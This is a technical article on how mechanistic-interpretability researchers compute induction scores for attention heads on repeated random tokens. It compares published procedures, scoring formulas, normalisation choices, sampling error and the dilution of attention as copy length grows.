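# How sequence construction and cutoffs affect induction scores measured on repeated random tokens

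## What the induction score measures and how published procedures compute it

An induction score is a number between 0 and 1 that researchers compute for a single attention head in a language model. They give the model a run of random tokens followed by the same run again. They then average the share of attention that the head places, at each token of the second run, on the token that followed its copy in the first run. A head with a high score is a candidate induction head. Several papers call the same quantity a prefix-matching score. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network's internal parts produce its outputs, use the score to find and rank induction heads and to decide which heads to switch off in an experiment.

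### Attention heads and the induction rule

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability that the token comes next. Most current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers, each with a set of attention heads. At every position, a head distributes a total weight of 1 over that position and the earlier ones, then passes forward a mixture of the information stored there, in proportion to the weights. "Attending to" a token just means putting weight on it. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers of 32 heads, for a total of 1,024.

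The attention weights of one head on one sequence form a table called the attention pattern. Each row holds the weights that one position, the query, gives to every position in the sequence, with one column per position. Every row sums to 1. Entries to the right of the main diagonal are zero because a query cannot attend to later positions.

When a token A reappears in a text after an earlier A B, an induction head attends to the earlier B and raises B's logit, making the model more likely to predict B next. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) give the example of a text that opens with "The cat sat on the mat" and later returns to "The cat", at which point induction heads promote "sat on the mat". They also made the larger claim that these heads might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning, which they defined as the fall in a model's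 prediction error between the early and late tokens of a text. That claim gave later researchers a reason to look for induction heads in other models, and they needed a test to find them.

The attention pattern below is for five tokens, A B C D E, repeated once. # marks the entry where a perfect induction head puts all its weight, and a dot marks any other entry where the head can put weight.

```
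                    position read
                    1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9  10
                    A  B  C  D  E  A  B  C  D  E
first     1  A      .
copy      2  B      .  .
          3  C      .  .  .
          4  D      .  .  .  .
          5  E      .  .  .  .  .
second    6  A      .  #  .  .  .  .
copy      7  B      .  .  #  .  .  .  .
          8  C      .  .  .  #  .  .  .  .
          9  D      .  .  .  .  #  .  .  .  .
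         10  E      .  .  .  .  .  #  .  .  .  .
```

The second A is at position 6. The first A was at position 1 and B followed it at position 2, so at position 6 the head should attend to position 2, four places back. At position 7 it should attend to position 3, also four places back. The marks form a straight line, called the induction diagonal, that lies N − 1 positions behind the query, where N is the number of tokens in one copy. The rows of the first copy have no marks because none of their tokens has occurred before.

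### The two-copy formula

Since the target always lies at the same distance, scoring a head takes one average along that line. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, define this average for a sequence of the same form. In slightly different notation it reads:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1} A_{N+k,\;k+1}$$

Here $A_{q,p}$ is the attention weight that the head places on position p from query position q, and k counts through the second copy, which occupies positions N + 1 to 2N. The query at position N + k is paired with position k + 1, which lies N − 1 places back. For N = 5, the sum runs over queries 6 to 9. A head with weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on the four marked entries would score 0.75, and a perfect head scores 1. By calculation, a head that spreads its weight evenly over every position it can attend to would score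 about 0.14 on the five-token example and about 0.014 on two copies of fifty tokens.

The sum excludes query 10 because its diagonal entry falls on position 6. The A at that position follows the first E, but it is also the first token of the second copy. Some procedures include this entry and others don't, which makes little difference when N is large.

A start-of-sequence token (BOS), the special marker that many models expect before a text, shifts every token by one position without changing the distances between them. Fedorchenko and Alumäe (2026) in effect number the marker as position 0 and arrive at the same formula in *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models*, which studies a type of speech recogniser that attaches a small trained module to a language model whose own weights stay fixed. With four copies of the random sequence, a token in the last copy has three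 earlier occurrences and so three correct targets, at N − 1, 2N − 1 and 3N − 1 positions back, and researchers have to choose how to combine the three attention weights.

The verbal definitions are less clear than the formula. Olsson and colleagues describe prefix matching as attention to previous tokens "that were followed by the current and/or recent tokens". Read literally, this means the token before the earlier A, N + 1 positions back, and not B. But they clearly mean B, because in the next sentence they describe the head as attending to the token that induction would predict. The wording dates from a correction of 20 September 2022, in which they withdrew the phrase "preceded by the current token", which was correct on a plain reading. Their recipe for the score has the same inversion, so anyone who codes it word for word will average the wrong diagonal. Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues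 (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, follow the recipe but write "succeeded" where the original has "preceded", and their pseudo-code reads the position after each earlier match.

### Why the tokens are random

In ordinary text, a head can attend to the same token as an induction head without doing induction. The *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, a reference for a software library that many interpretability researchers use, gives the example of a news article about Michael Jordan. At a second "Michael", an induction head attends to the earlier "Jordan". But that pair appears many times in large training datasets, and a head that favours surnames after a first name would attend to the same place. Olsson and colleagues chose random sequences to exclude a similar alternative, a copying head that attends to any earlier token that could plausibly come next,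 whether or not it has followed the current token before.

The statistics of language don't help a model predict random tokens, so the first copy is its only source of information about what comes next. The notebook runs GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads, on fifty random tokens repeated once, and plots the prediction error by position. Predictions are terrible throughout the first copy and become very good at the halfway point. When the notebook then averages attention 49 positions back, head 5 of layer 5 stands out with an extremely high score.

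Bansal and colleagues also drop the most and least common tokens. They say that this and random sampling are meant to remove the effects of text the model has memorised. The drawback is that the model receives input unlike anything in its training. A notebook in the documentation of Penzai, a library for inspecting neural networks, notes that Google's Gemma tends to get confused when token IDs are drawn uniformly at random.

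Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models*, computed induction scores on both random tokens and well-formed prompts for SpiritLM, a version of Llama-2-7B with further training on speech. In the well-formed prompts, the model has to turn text into speech after seeing examples. For these prompts, they averaged the attention from each recurring token to the token that followed its earlier occurrence. The two methods gave a similar distribution of scores across heads. This suggests that the scores carry over to normal input, but the comparison covers only one model and one task.

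A head can get a perfect score on repeated random tokens without matching any tokens. For example, a head that always attended exactly 49 positions back would do so on two copies of fifty tokens. Varying N from one sequence to the next would expose such a head. Only Bansal and colleagues vary N this way, using copies of 25 to 223 tokens, though they do it because their model accepts long inputs.

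### Behaviour, mechanism and copying

The term "induction head" has two definitions, both of which the post *Some common confusion about induction heads* traces to Anthropic. The first describes a mechanism in two-layer attention-only transformers, and the second describes behaviour on repeated random tokens. According to the post, people who cite the Anthropic papers do not always acknowledge the difference, and the behavioural definition is useful but incomplete.

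The mechanism requires two heads in different layers. A head computes each attention weight from the information stored at the query position and at the position it attends to, and the token B alone does not show that A came before it. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends one step back from every position and adds the identity of the preceding token to the information stored there. The position of B then includes the information that A preceded it, which the query from the second A matches in a later layer. A model with one layer therefore cannot contain induction heads. Researchers call the weights that determine where a head attends its QK circuit, and those that determine what it writes its OV circuit. To establish that a head is an induction head in the mechanistic sense, they must trace this path through the weights.

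Olsson and colleagues built a weight-based measure of this kind. They rated how strongly each head in the earlier layers attends to the previous token on a sample text. For each of those heads, they computed the matrix through which the later head compares the current token with what the earlier head has written. They then combined the matrices, weighting each by its head's rating, and took the trace (the sum of the eigenvalues). A large positive value means that the later head favours positions whose recorded previous token matches the current one. In small attention-only models, this measure correlated well with the score on random repeats.

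That correlation is direct evidence that the behavioural score tracks the mechanism, but it covers only small models. In larger models, which also contain MLP layers (the parts of a transformer that process each position separately), the authors found weight analysis much more complicated, so they defined induction heads by behaviour. Later users of the score have mostly acknowledged that this definition is behavioural. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, state in a footnote that they mean "behavioural induction heads" and that a true induction head needs mechanistic verification. Pouw and colleagues likewise call the score a behavioural proxy.

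The induction score covers only half of Olsson and colleagues' behavioural definition, which requires a head to attend to the right token and also to raise that token's logit. The score depends only on the attention pattern, so a head that attended perfectly along the diagonal and then lowered the logit of B would score 1. This could matter in practice, since Fedorchenko and Alumäe point out that earlier work has found "copy-suppression heads", which act on the logits of copied tokens, in text models.

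A separate test measures copying. Olsson and colleagues use 25 random tokens without repeating them and convert the head's output directly into changes in the logits. They subtract the mean change, discard negative values, and compute how much of the remaining increase goes to the attended token. They then rescale the result to run from −1 to 1. Bansal and colleagues consider only the token that receives the most attention at each step, compare its increase with those of the other tokens the head can attend to, and do not rescale the result. The two copying scores are therefore on different scales, although the second is based on the first.

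Crosbie and Shutova leave out copying and argue that prefix matching suffices, because high prefix-matching scores point specifically to induction heads, whereas less relevant heads often copy strongly too. This is a good reason not to select heads by copying alone, but arguably a weaker reason to ignore copying among heads that already match prefixes. The joint distribution of the two scores in Olsson and colleagues gives some support to using prefix matching alone. Heads with a positive prefix-matching score were more likely to have a positive copying score, and the link was strongest among the highest scorers, so the induction-head label is most reliable for those heads.

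### Nine procedures compared

Published procedures have two main lines of descent, one with four copies and one with two. The four-copy line starts with Olsson and colleagues, who generate 25 random tokens, repeat them until there are four copies, put a start-of-sequence token in front, and average over ten such examples. Bansal and colleagues adapted this to OPT-66B, a Meta model with 66 billion parameters and 4,608 heads. Their appendix gives the steps in pseudo-code:

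- For each seed s from 1 to 100, set the copy length to L = 2s + 23 and draw L different tokens, leaving out the 4% most common and the 4% least common.
- Repeat the copy four times and run the model on the result.
- For every token after the first copy, find all its earlier occurrences and add up the weights that the head places on the tokens just after them.
- Divide the total by 3L, the number of queries, and average over the hundred sequences.

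Crosbie and Shutova follow this version for Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B (48 layers with 48 heads each), but use a 50-token copy and five sequences. Pouw and colleagues also use 50 tokens but increase the number of sequences to 25 for robustness. They run the test separately on text tokens, speech tokens, and a random mixture with 25 tokens of each type.

Procedures that use two copies of a sequence average attention along a single diagonal of the attention matrix. The code in TransformerLens draws ten sequences of fifty token IDs between 1,000 and 9,999, repeats each sequence once, and averages the attention to the token 49 positions back. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, use the same library to score the heads of 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, drawing a thousand sequences per model. They wanted to know whether induction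 heads or function vector heads matter more when a model learns a task from a few examples in its prompt. Fedorchenko and Alumäe also repeat fifty tokens once, after a start-of-sequence token. Bajaj and colleagues, who compare how language models and people recall lists, repeat a run of 1,000 common tokens once.

Course material has also spread the two-copy form. ARENA, a training programme in AI safety research, has students write a function that generates repeated tokens. The script *induction_experiment.py* reuses that function with copies of 63 tokens. It evaluates logits, rather than computing an attention score, to decide which heads of a two-layer model it can remove, so it documents only how the sequence is constructed.

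| Procedure | Tokens per copy | Copies | Token pool | BOS | Sequences averaged | Selection rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | 25 | 4 | Random; most and least common excluded, share not stated | Yes | 10 | None in the definition; a continuum of scores |
| Bansal and colleagues | 25 to 223 | 4 | All different; top and bottom 4% excluded | Not stated | 100 | None in the scoring algorithm |
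| Crosbie and Shutova | 50 | 4 | Random; top and bottom 4% excluded | Not stated | 5 | Top 1% and top 3% of heads |
| Pouw and colleagues | 50 | 4 | All different; top and bottom 4% excluded | Not stated | 25 | Top 50 heads, chosen on task prompts and not on the random sequences |
| TransformerLens | 50 | 2 | Token numbers 1,000 to 9,999 | Not added | 10 | None; heat map of all heads |
| Yin and Steinhardt | 50 | 2 | Uniform; any exclusions not stated | Not stated | 1,000 | Top 2% of heads |
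| Fedorchenko and Alumäe | 50 | 2 | Uniform over the vocabulary | Yes | 40 | Top 10 heads, or top 3% |
| Bajaj and colleagues | 1,000 | 2 | Commonly used tokens; list not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Ranking; the top 1 to 300 heads removed in steps |
| *induction_experiment.py* (ARENA generator) | 63 | 2 | Whole vocabulary | Yes | 64 | No attention score |

A study's method may differ substantially from the procedure it cites. Bajaj and colleagues cite Olsson and colleagues for their procedure but use forty times as many tokens per copy and half as many copies. In their test, the correct target is 999 positions before the query, compared with 24 for the nearest target in the original. Results from both tests are called induction scores or prefix-matching scores, so readers can't tell from the name which test was used.

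Five of the seven papers do not say whether they used a start-of-sequence token, the most frequent omission. They may still have used one, because some software adds the token by default when it converts text into tokens, though not when a researcher supplies token numbers directly. Olsson and colleagues specified the token because, without it, some heads that matched prefixes on real text got anomalously low scores on the test sequences.

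Whether a token can occur twice within one copy is often just as unclear. Bansal and colleagues rule it out, as do Pouw and colleagues. The code in TransformerLens and in *induction_experiment.py* allows it, because each token is drawn independently. Olsson and colleagues, Crosbie and Shutova, and Yin and Steinhardt say only that the tokens are random. Yin and Steinhardt also add up fifty weights and normalise "by total attention mass" without specifying which rows that total covers. The total is 50 over the fifty rows of the second copy but 100 over all hundred rows, which would halve the same head's score.

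The number of queries behind a score also varies more than the sequences column shows, because longer copies and additional copies supply more queries. By calculation, Olsson and colleagues average over 750 queries per head (75 in each of ten sequences), as do Crosbie and Shutova (150 in each of five). The figure is 1,960 for Fedorchenko and Alumäe, 3,750 for Pouw and colleagues, 37,200 for Bansal and colleagues and 50,000 for Yin and Steinhardt. Queries from one sequence share the same tokens and are not independent, so five sequences with 150 queries each probably estimate a score less precisely than ten with 75.

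All the papers that pick out a set of induction heads take the highest-ranked heads rather than those above a fixed score, such as the 0.4 cutoff used elsewhere. The number they take varies, even among Llama-3-8B, Llama-2-7B and SpiritLM, which each have 1,024 heads. Crosbie and Shutova switch off about 10 or about 31 heads in Llama-3-8B. Yin and Steinhardt's 2% rule gives about 20 in Llama-2-7B. In SpiritLM, Pouw and colleagues take 50 heads for speech tokens and 50 for text tokens, and the two sets share half their heads.

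## Which attention weights are averaged

The attention pattern for two copies of fifty tokens has 5,050 entries that can be nonzero, and an induction score averages about fifty of them. A researcher has to choose which diagonal to average. If the sequence has more than two copies, each query after the second copy has several correct targets, and the researcher also has to choose how to combine their attention weights. Depending on these choices, the same head can score 0.5 or 1 on the same sequence.

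### Three neighbouring diagonals

The induction diagonal is N − 1 positions back from the query. Two nearby diagonals correspond to the earlier copy of the query's own token, N positions back, and the token before that copy, N + 1 positions back. In the five-token example, the second C is at position 8, D is four positions back, the first C is five back, and B is six back. An induction head attends to D, so it scores close to 1 on the N − 1 diagonal and close to 0 on the other two.

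A shift of one position therefore changes which heads score highest. The documentation for `transformer_lens.head_detector` lists separate detection patterns for induction heads and for duplicate-token heads, which attend to earlier occurrences of the same token. Code that read the attention weights N positions back would rank duplicate-token heads first and miss the induction heads.

Taken literally, different passages in Olsson and colleagues describe all three diagonals:

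| Wording | Where it appears | Token it describes | Positions back |
|---|---|---|---|
| "tokens that were preceded by the current token" | Text withdrawn in September 2022 | The one after the earlier occurrence | N − 1 |
| "previous tokens that were followed by the current and/or recent tokens" | Definition of prefix matching | The one before it | N + 1 |
| "the tokens that preceded the same token in earlier repeats" | Recipe for the score | The one before it | N + 1 |
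| "attends to previous instances of the present token" | Explanation of why the scores identify induction heads | The earlier occurrence itself | N |
| "find tokens preceded by the present token" | Introduction, web version | The one after it | N − 1 |

The September 2022 correction changed the wording in two places but not in the introduction to the web version, where Olsson and colleagues still use "preceded" in the sense that gives the right diagonal.

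Their code probably still averaged the right diagonal. Its scores in small models correlated well with their weight-based measure, which would be hard to explain if the code had averaged the N + 1 diagonal, where an induction head puts almost no weight. Tom Lieberum, who looked for induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo and published a comment alongside the paper, also understood the criterion this way. He restated it as attention from the last A to the previous B.

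This confusion appears in code and teaching material. The blog post *induction heads* describes a first attempt that read N positions back. Its author corrected this after noticing that the target in a worked example didn't match the explanation. In Transformer Math's online tutorial *Induction Heads & ICL*, the code reads N − 1 positions back, but the text describes that position as the one where the current token last appeared. A programmer can catch an error in the code by filling in a small attention pattern by hand, with a weight of 1 at every correct target, and checking that the scoring function returns 1.

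### Combining several earlier matches

In a four-copy sequence, a query in copy c has c − 1 earlier matches, so there is one correct target in copy 2, two in copy 3 and three in copy 4. Let M(q) be the set of positions that directly follow an earlier occurrence of the token at query q. Copies 2 to 4 contain 3N queries, which together have N + 2N + 3N = 6N targets. There are at least three ways to turn the weights on those targets into a score:

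$$\text{pooled average} = \frac{1}{6N}\sum_{q}\sum_{p \in M(q)} A_{q,p}$$

$$\text{per-query average} = \frac{1}{3N}\sum_{q}\frac{1}{|M(q)|}\sum_{p \in M(q)} A_{q,p}$$

$$\text{sum over matches} = \frac{1}{3N}\sum_{q}\sum_{p \in M(q)} A_{q,p}$$

The pooled average is the mean of all 6N entries. The per-query average takes the mean over each query's targets, then averages these means over queries. The sum over matches adds the weights on each query's targets, then averages these sums over queries.

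With four copies, a perfect head, which puts all its attention on correct targets, would get a different score under each rule. Each of the 3N queries has a total weight of 1, and there are 6N entries, so the pooled average is 0.5. The per-query average is 1 in copy 2, 1/2 in copy 3 and 1/3 in copy 4, or about 0.61 overall. The sum over matches is 1. These calculated scores are the maximum for any head. For C copies, the maximum pooled average is 2/C. With two copies, each query has only one target, so the three rules agree.

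On four copies, the pooled average is half the sum over matches for every head, because the two formulas differ only in their divisor. Both scores rank heads in the same order, but a cutoff of 0.4 on the pooled average is as strict as a cutoff of 0.8 on the sum.

The per-query average can change the ranking of heads because it gives later copies less weight. Suppose one head places 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9 of its attention on correct targets in copies 2, 3 and 4, while another places 0.65 in all three. The first head scores higher under the sum over matches (0.70 to 0.65) but lower under the per-query average (0.37 to 0.40).

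Readers often can't tell from a published description which rule the code applied. Olsson and colleagues define their score as the average of all the matching entries, which, taken literally, is the pooled average. Crosbie and Shutova also describe averaging the attention from each token to the tokens that followed it in earlier repeats. But they report scores of up to 0.98 for Llama-3-8B on four copies, and neither kind of averaging can produce a score above 0.61 there, so their code must do something else.

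Crosbie and Shutova most likely summed the weights, since they follow Bansal and colleagues, whose pseudo-code sums over matches. A score of 0.98 would then mean that the head puts 98% of its attention on tokens that followed an earlier occurrence. The score rules out both averages but doesn't prove that they summed, because code that read only the most recent match could also give 0.98 if the head concentrated on that match. About 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or more. If those scores are sums, the pooled average would give the same heads 0.15 or more.

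The mismatch also makes Olsson and colleagues' scores harder to interpret. Their wording suggests the pooled average, but Crosbie and Shutova's similar wording evidently describes some other calculation. Readers comparing scores from the two papers can't tell whether to double one of them. The highest score reported for a four-copy sequence can help identify the calculation. A maximum above 0.61 rules out both averages, and one between 0.5 and 0.61 rules out the pooled average. A maximum below 0.5 leaves all the rules possible.

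### Heads that favour the latest or earliest match

The definition of induction doesn't specify which earlier occurrence a head should attend to, and heads differ in which they use. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* repeated seven times. They identified induction heads by comparing attention patterns with that of one characteristic head, and examined those in layer 15. Head 1 attended mostly to the latest repetition and head 6 to the first. Head 4 spread its attention about equally over all of them. Head 7 did much the same but also attended to tokens around each earlier occurrence.

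Whether these preferences affect a score depends on which matches the rule includes. The table gives calculated scores on four copies for three idealised heads, each of which puts all its attention on correct targets.

| Rule | All on the latest match | Even over matches | All on the earliest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Per-query average | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
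| Sum over matches | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Latest match only (N − 1 diagonal) | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Earliest match only | 0.33 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Largest single weight | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |

The first three rules count every match, so a head's score doesn't depend on which matches it prefers, whereas its score on the N − 1 diagonal does. If code written for two copies were run on a four-copy sequence, a head that always attended to the earliest match would score 0.33, even though it attended to a correct target at every query. On seven copies it would score 0.17, and a head that spread its attention evenly across the matches would score 0.41. A head like head 6 could therefore fall below a cutoff that head 1 easily passes.

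None of the rules gives full credit to a head like head 7. They exclude weight on the neighbours of a correct target, even though the head is clearly locating the earlier occurrences.

Saanum and Schulz's evidence for these types is descriptive. It comes from attention maps for one phrase in one layer of one model, and they don't report how much weight each head placed on each repetition. The phrase is also real text that may have been in the model's training data. The maps show that such preferences exist, but not how common they are or how strong they would be on random tokens.

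Some heads' attention also depends on what surrounds a match. When Saanum and Schulz scrambled the word order of the third repetition, heads 4 and 7 almost stopped attending to it. They then presented three scrambled versions of the phrase three times each, in mixed order. Head 7 attended to all versions equally at first, but after the third repetition it attended mainly to successors from earlier copies of the current version.

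In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) tested this more systematically in three Qwen2.5 models. They selected induction heads by running the models on random tokens repeated twice and comparing each head's attention pattern with an ideal one. They then put eight random tokens in four different orders and presented each order eight times in a shuffled sequence. A token could therefore have several successors, and only the preceding tokens indicated which one to expect.

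Some of the selected heads, mostly in later layers, were adaptive and learned to attend to the successor from the matching order. Others, in earlier layers, were static and spread their attention across successors. The same difference appeared in ordinary English. In a prompt that mentioned San Antonio and San Francisco and then pointed to San Antonio as the answer, one adaptive head attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while a static head attended to both about equally.

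Both kinds had passed the same two-copy test, which can't distinguish them because each query has only one target. Adding more copies of the same sequence wouldn't help, since all of a query's matches would have the same context.

An ablation in the same study suggests that finding successors and choosing between them are partly separate abilities. The sum over matches measures only the first. When Saanum and colleagues removed a head in Qwen2.5-1.5B that attends one token back, an induction head in the next layer still attended mainly to successor tokens but almost completely lost its ability to pick the ones from the right context.

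### Entries at the edges

Bajaj and colleagues leave out the last query of the second copy, which gives N − 1 terms, although that query's diagonal entry is also a correct target. Yin and Steinhardt write a sum of fifty terms for fifty-token copies, but the last term refers to a fifty-first token that the first copy doesn't have. A perfect head still scores 1 if their code uses the next position in the sequence, but scores 0.98 if the code drops the term and still divides by fifty.

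Other code includes rows from the first copy, where no induction is possible. Transformer Math's scoring function uses PyTorch, a machine-learning library, to average the full diagonal 49 places below the main one. In a 100-by-100 pattern, that diagonal has 51 entries. Fifty belong to queries in the second copy. The other is the weight from the last token of the first copy to the first position in the sequence. In the five-token example, it's the entry at query 5 and position 1. The *Induction Heads Demo* for FlexModel, another software library, extracts the full diagonal in the same way.

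The extra entry can be large, because induction heads often attend to the first position when they have nothing to match. *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes this behaviour in a two-layer model. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research gives a rough idea of its importance in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. He replaced an induction head's attention scores in a two-layer model with a simple rule that made the head attend only to the first token and to exact matches. The rule recovered about 65% of the performance that the model lost when he removed the head.

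By calculation, the extra entry makes up 1/(N + 1) of the average, or about 0.02 for 50-token copies. A head that puts all its attention on the first position and never matches anything would score 0.02 when it should score 0. A head that averages 0.40 over the second copy would score 0.41 if the extra entry held a weight of 1 and 0.39 if it held a weight of 0. The extra entry matters only for heads very close to a cutoff, although its share doubles to about 0.04 for 25-token copies.

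Adding a start-of-sequence token gives the diagonal N + 2 entries, including a second unwanted one. Both unwanted entries come from the first copy. One is the attention from that copy's second-to-last token to the start-of-sequence token, and the other is the attention from its last token to the first random token. A head that attends by default to the start-of-sequence token puts weight on only the first of these, so with fifty-token copies it scores 51/52, or 0.98, even if it is otherwise perfect. Averaging only over the rows of the second copy removes both entries.

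### Normalising by total attention

Yin and Steinhardt divide their sum by the "total attention mass", which is the same for every head whether it is 50 or 100. Dividing by 50 better fits their stated aim of a value between 0 and 1, because dividing by 100 would limit the value to 0.5.

The choice doesn't affect the paper's main results, which depend on rank. Halving every score changes neither which heads are in the top 2% nor the finding that, in most of the models, the top function vector heads are at around the 90th to 95th percentile of induction scores. But anyone who applied a fixed cutoff to these scores would need to know which total the paper used.

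If the code ignores some positions, the total attention counted is no longer the same for every head. The TransformerLens detector can leave out the start-of-sequence token, the current token or both when it compares a head's pattern with the ideal one. Yin and Steinhardt computed their scores with TransformerLens but don't say whether they used its detector. Suppose one head places 0.3 of its attention on the correct target and 0.6 on the first position, while another places 0.5 on the target and nothing on the first position. Their ordinary scores are 0.3 and 0.5. Dividing each score by the head's attention outside the first position gives 0.75 and 0.5, which reverses their order. The new score is a different measure, the correct target's share of the attention outside the first position.

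The detector can also add up the absolute differences between a head's attention pattern and an ideal pattern of ones and zeros. If it compares every position, this ranks heads in the same order as the ordinary two-copy score, because the total depends only on how much weight each head puts on the correct targets. Each row of the first copy adds 1 for every head, since the ideal pattern is empty there. Each row of the second copy adds 2(1 − a), where a is the weight on the correct target. Half of this is the weight missing from the target, and half is the weight placed elsewhere. If the comparison skips the first position, attention to that position no longer counts as an error, and heads that attend to it move up the ranking.

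### Sampling error

A score also depends on which random tokens are drawn. If a head's score has a standard deviation of σ across sequences, its average over n independent sequences has a standard error of σ/√n. If we assume a σ of 0.05 for illustration, the standard error is 0.022 for the five sequences that Crosbie and Shutova use, 0.016 for Olsson and colleagues' ten, and 0.0016 for Yin and Steinhardt's thousand. The actual σ probably differs between heads, since scores near 0 or 1 have less room to vary.

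Errors of this size hardly affect a head that scores 0.98, but they matter more for heads near the cutoff for selection. Crosbie and Shutova remove the top 3% of heads in Llama-3-8B. About 3% of heads score 0.3 or more, so the lowest-scoring heads removed must score close to 0.3. With a standard error of 0.022, two standard errors either side of 0.3 is about 0.26 to 0.34, and scoring on five new sequences could move heads in that range into or out of the group. The order of two heads may be more stable than their separate errors suggest, because both are scored on the same sequences and an unusual sequence may shift both scores in the same direction.

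Using more sequences reduces only this random error. A pooled average over four-copy sequences can't exceed 0.5, even with a thousand sequences. For Bansal and colleagues, the same assumed spread would give a standard error of 0.005 across 100 sequences. But their copies vary in length, so the spread between sequences would include any effect of length as well as random variation.

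## Sequence length and the number of copies

A longer copy gives a head more positions to divide its attention among and puts the correct target farther back. Published tests use copies of 25 to 1,000 tokens. No study appears to have scored the same heads at several copy lengths with everything else fixed, so the size of the effect has to be calculated and checked against measurements made for other purposes.

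### How longer copies dilute attention

A head first gives each position it can see a raw number, called an attention logit. The softmax function then turns these logits into weights, by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. Suppose that the correct target's logit is D higher than the logits of all other positions, which are equal. If the query can see n positions, the target's weight is:

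$$w = \frac{e^{D}}{e^{D} + n - 1}$$

Each extra position adds 1 to the denominator and nothing to the numerator, so the weight falls as the sequence grows. Researchers call this attention dilution. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes it as a budget of 1 shared among more positions.

With two copies, the queries in the second copy can attend to between N + 1 and 2N positions, or about 1.5N on average. The table gives calculated scores for three heads at that average and the lead a head needs to reach a cutoff of 0.4.

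| Target's lead, D | N = 25 (n ≈ 38) | N = 50 (n ≈ 75) | N = 1,000 (n ≈ 1,500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| Lead needed to score 0.4 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 6.9 |

The head with D = 6 easily passes the cutoff at 25 and 50 tokens and fails it at 1,000, although it prefers the correct target just as strongly in all three tests. Rearranging the formula shows how much lead each increase in length costs:

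$$\ln\frac{w}{1-w} = D - \ln(n-1)$$

Doubling the copy length lowers the left-hand side by about 0.7, and going from 50 to 1,000 tokens lowers it by 3.0. Scoring a model's heads at several copy lengths and plotting the left-hand side against ln(n − 1) would test this. If the assumptions hold, each head's points will lie on a line with a slope of −1.

Under these assumptions, a larger D always gives a higher score, so length changes the gaps between the heads' scores but not their order. The heads with D = 6 and D = 8 are 0.13 apart at 50 tokens and 0.45 apart at 1,000. Long copies are therefore better for telling strong heads apart, while short copies are better for weak heads, whose scores all approach zero in long sequences. Because the order stays the same, dilution affects a study that takes the top 2% of heads less than one that uses a fixed cutoff.

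Copy length can vary even within one study. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) uses the 50-token copies of TransformerLens but shortens them to half the context length for models that can't fit two copies. A model with a 32-token context would get 16-token copies. By calculation, a head with D = 4 would score 0.70 on 16-token copies and 0.42 on 50-token copies, so heads in models with very short contexts would look stronger than equivalent heads in models tested on 50-token copies.

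### Unequal competitors

Real competitors are not equal. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, derive a more general formula for L visible positions:

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + (L-1)\,\bar{r}}$$

Here r̄ is the average, over all competitors, of e raised to the competitor's logit minus the target's. Competitors with logits close to the target's dominate this average. When D = 6 for ordinary tokens, a single token with a logit only 1 below the target's adds as much to the average as 148 ordinary ones.

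The paper tests the formula on small one-layer models whose single head had to attend to the token one, two or three places back. The models were trained on sequences of 8 to 16 tokens, and their attention was measured at lengths from 12 to 48. A curve of the predicted form fitted the decline in attention with R² between 0.91 and 0.94. A lower bound based on the closest competitor held but was loose. These results support the formula's shape over a fourfold range of lengths for heads that select by position. The experiment doesn't cover induction, which the paper leaves for later work.

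The most important exception to equal competition is probably the attention sink, a position that collects attention whatever its content. For example, two heads could both score 0.5 on fifty-token copies, with the first head spreading the other half of its attention evenly over 74 competitors and the second putting it all on a sink at the first position. On copies of 1,000 tokens, the first head's score falls to about 0.05, while the second still scores 0.5 because the added tokens get almost none of its attention. Testing at both lengths could therefore distinguish heads that look the same on the shorter copies.

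Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels and found that about 60% of the attention went to sinks. The definition of a sink was broad and included the first 64 positions and every newline, and the passages were not repeated random tokens. The result still suggests that many heads behave more like the second head in the example than the first.

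*FocuSFT* (2026) describes a known attention bias towards the beginning and end of the context, regardless of content. In a two-copy test, the first queries of the second copy have their targets near the beginning of the sequence, and the last queries have theirs near the middle. A head with this bias would tend to score higher on the early queries than on the late ones, and an average over the whole copy would hide the difference.

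In large models, measured attention to a target falls with length, but less than equal competition would predict. *LongGuard* (2026) examined six models that screen text for unsafe content. As harmless filler lengthened the text from about 250 to 32,000 tokens, the deciding token's attention to an unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1. The formula predicts a 64-fold fall for a single head that starts with half its attention on the passage. Sinks could explain part of the gap, and so could heads with a very large lead, since the measured figures average over all heads. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) also reports that, in a fixed model, attention to the target decays sharply as the context gets longer.

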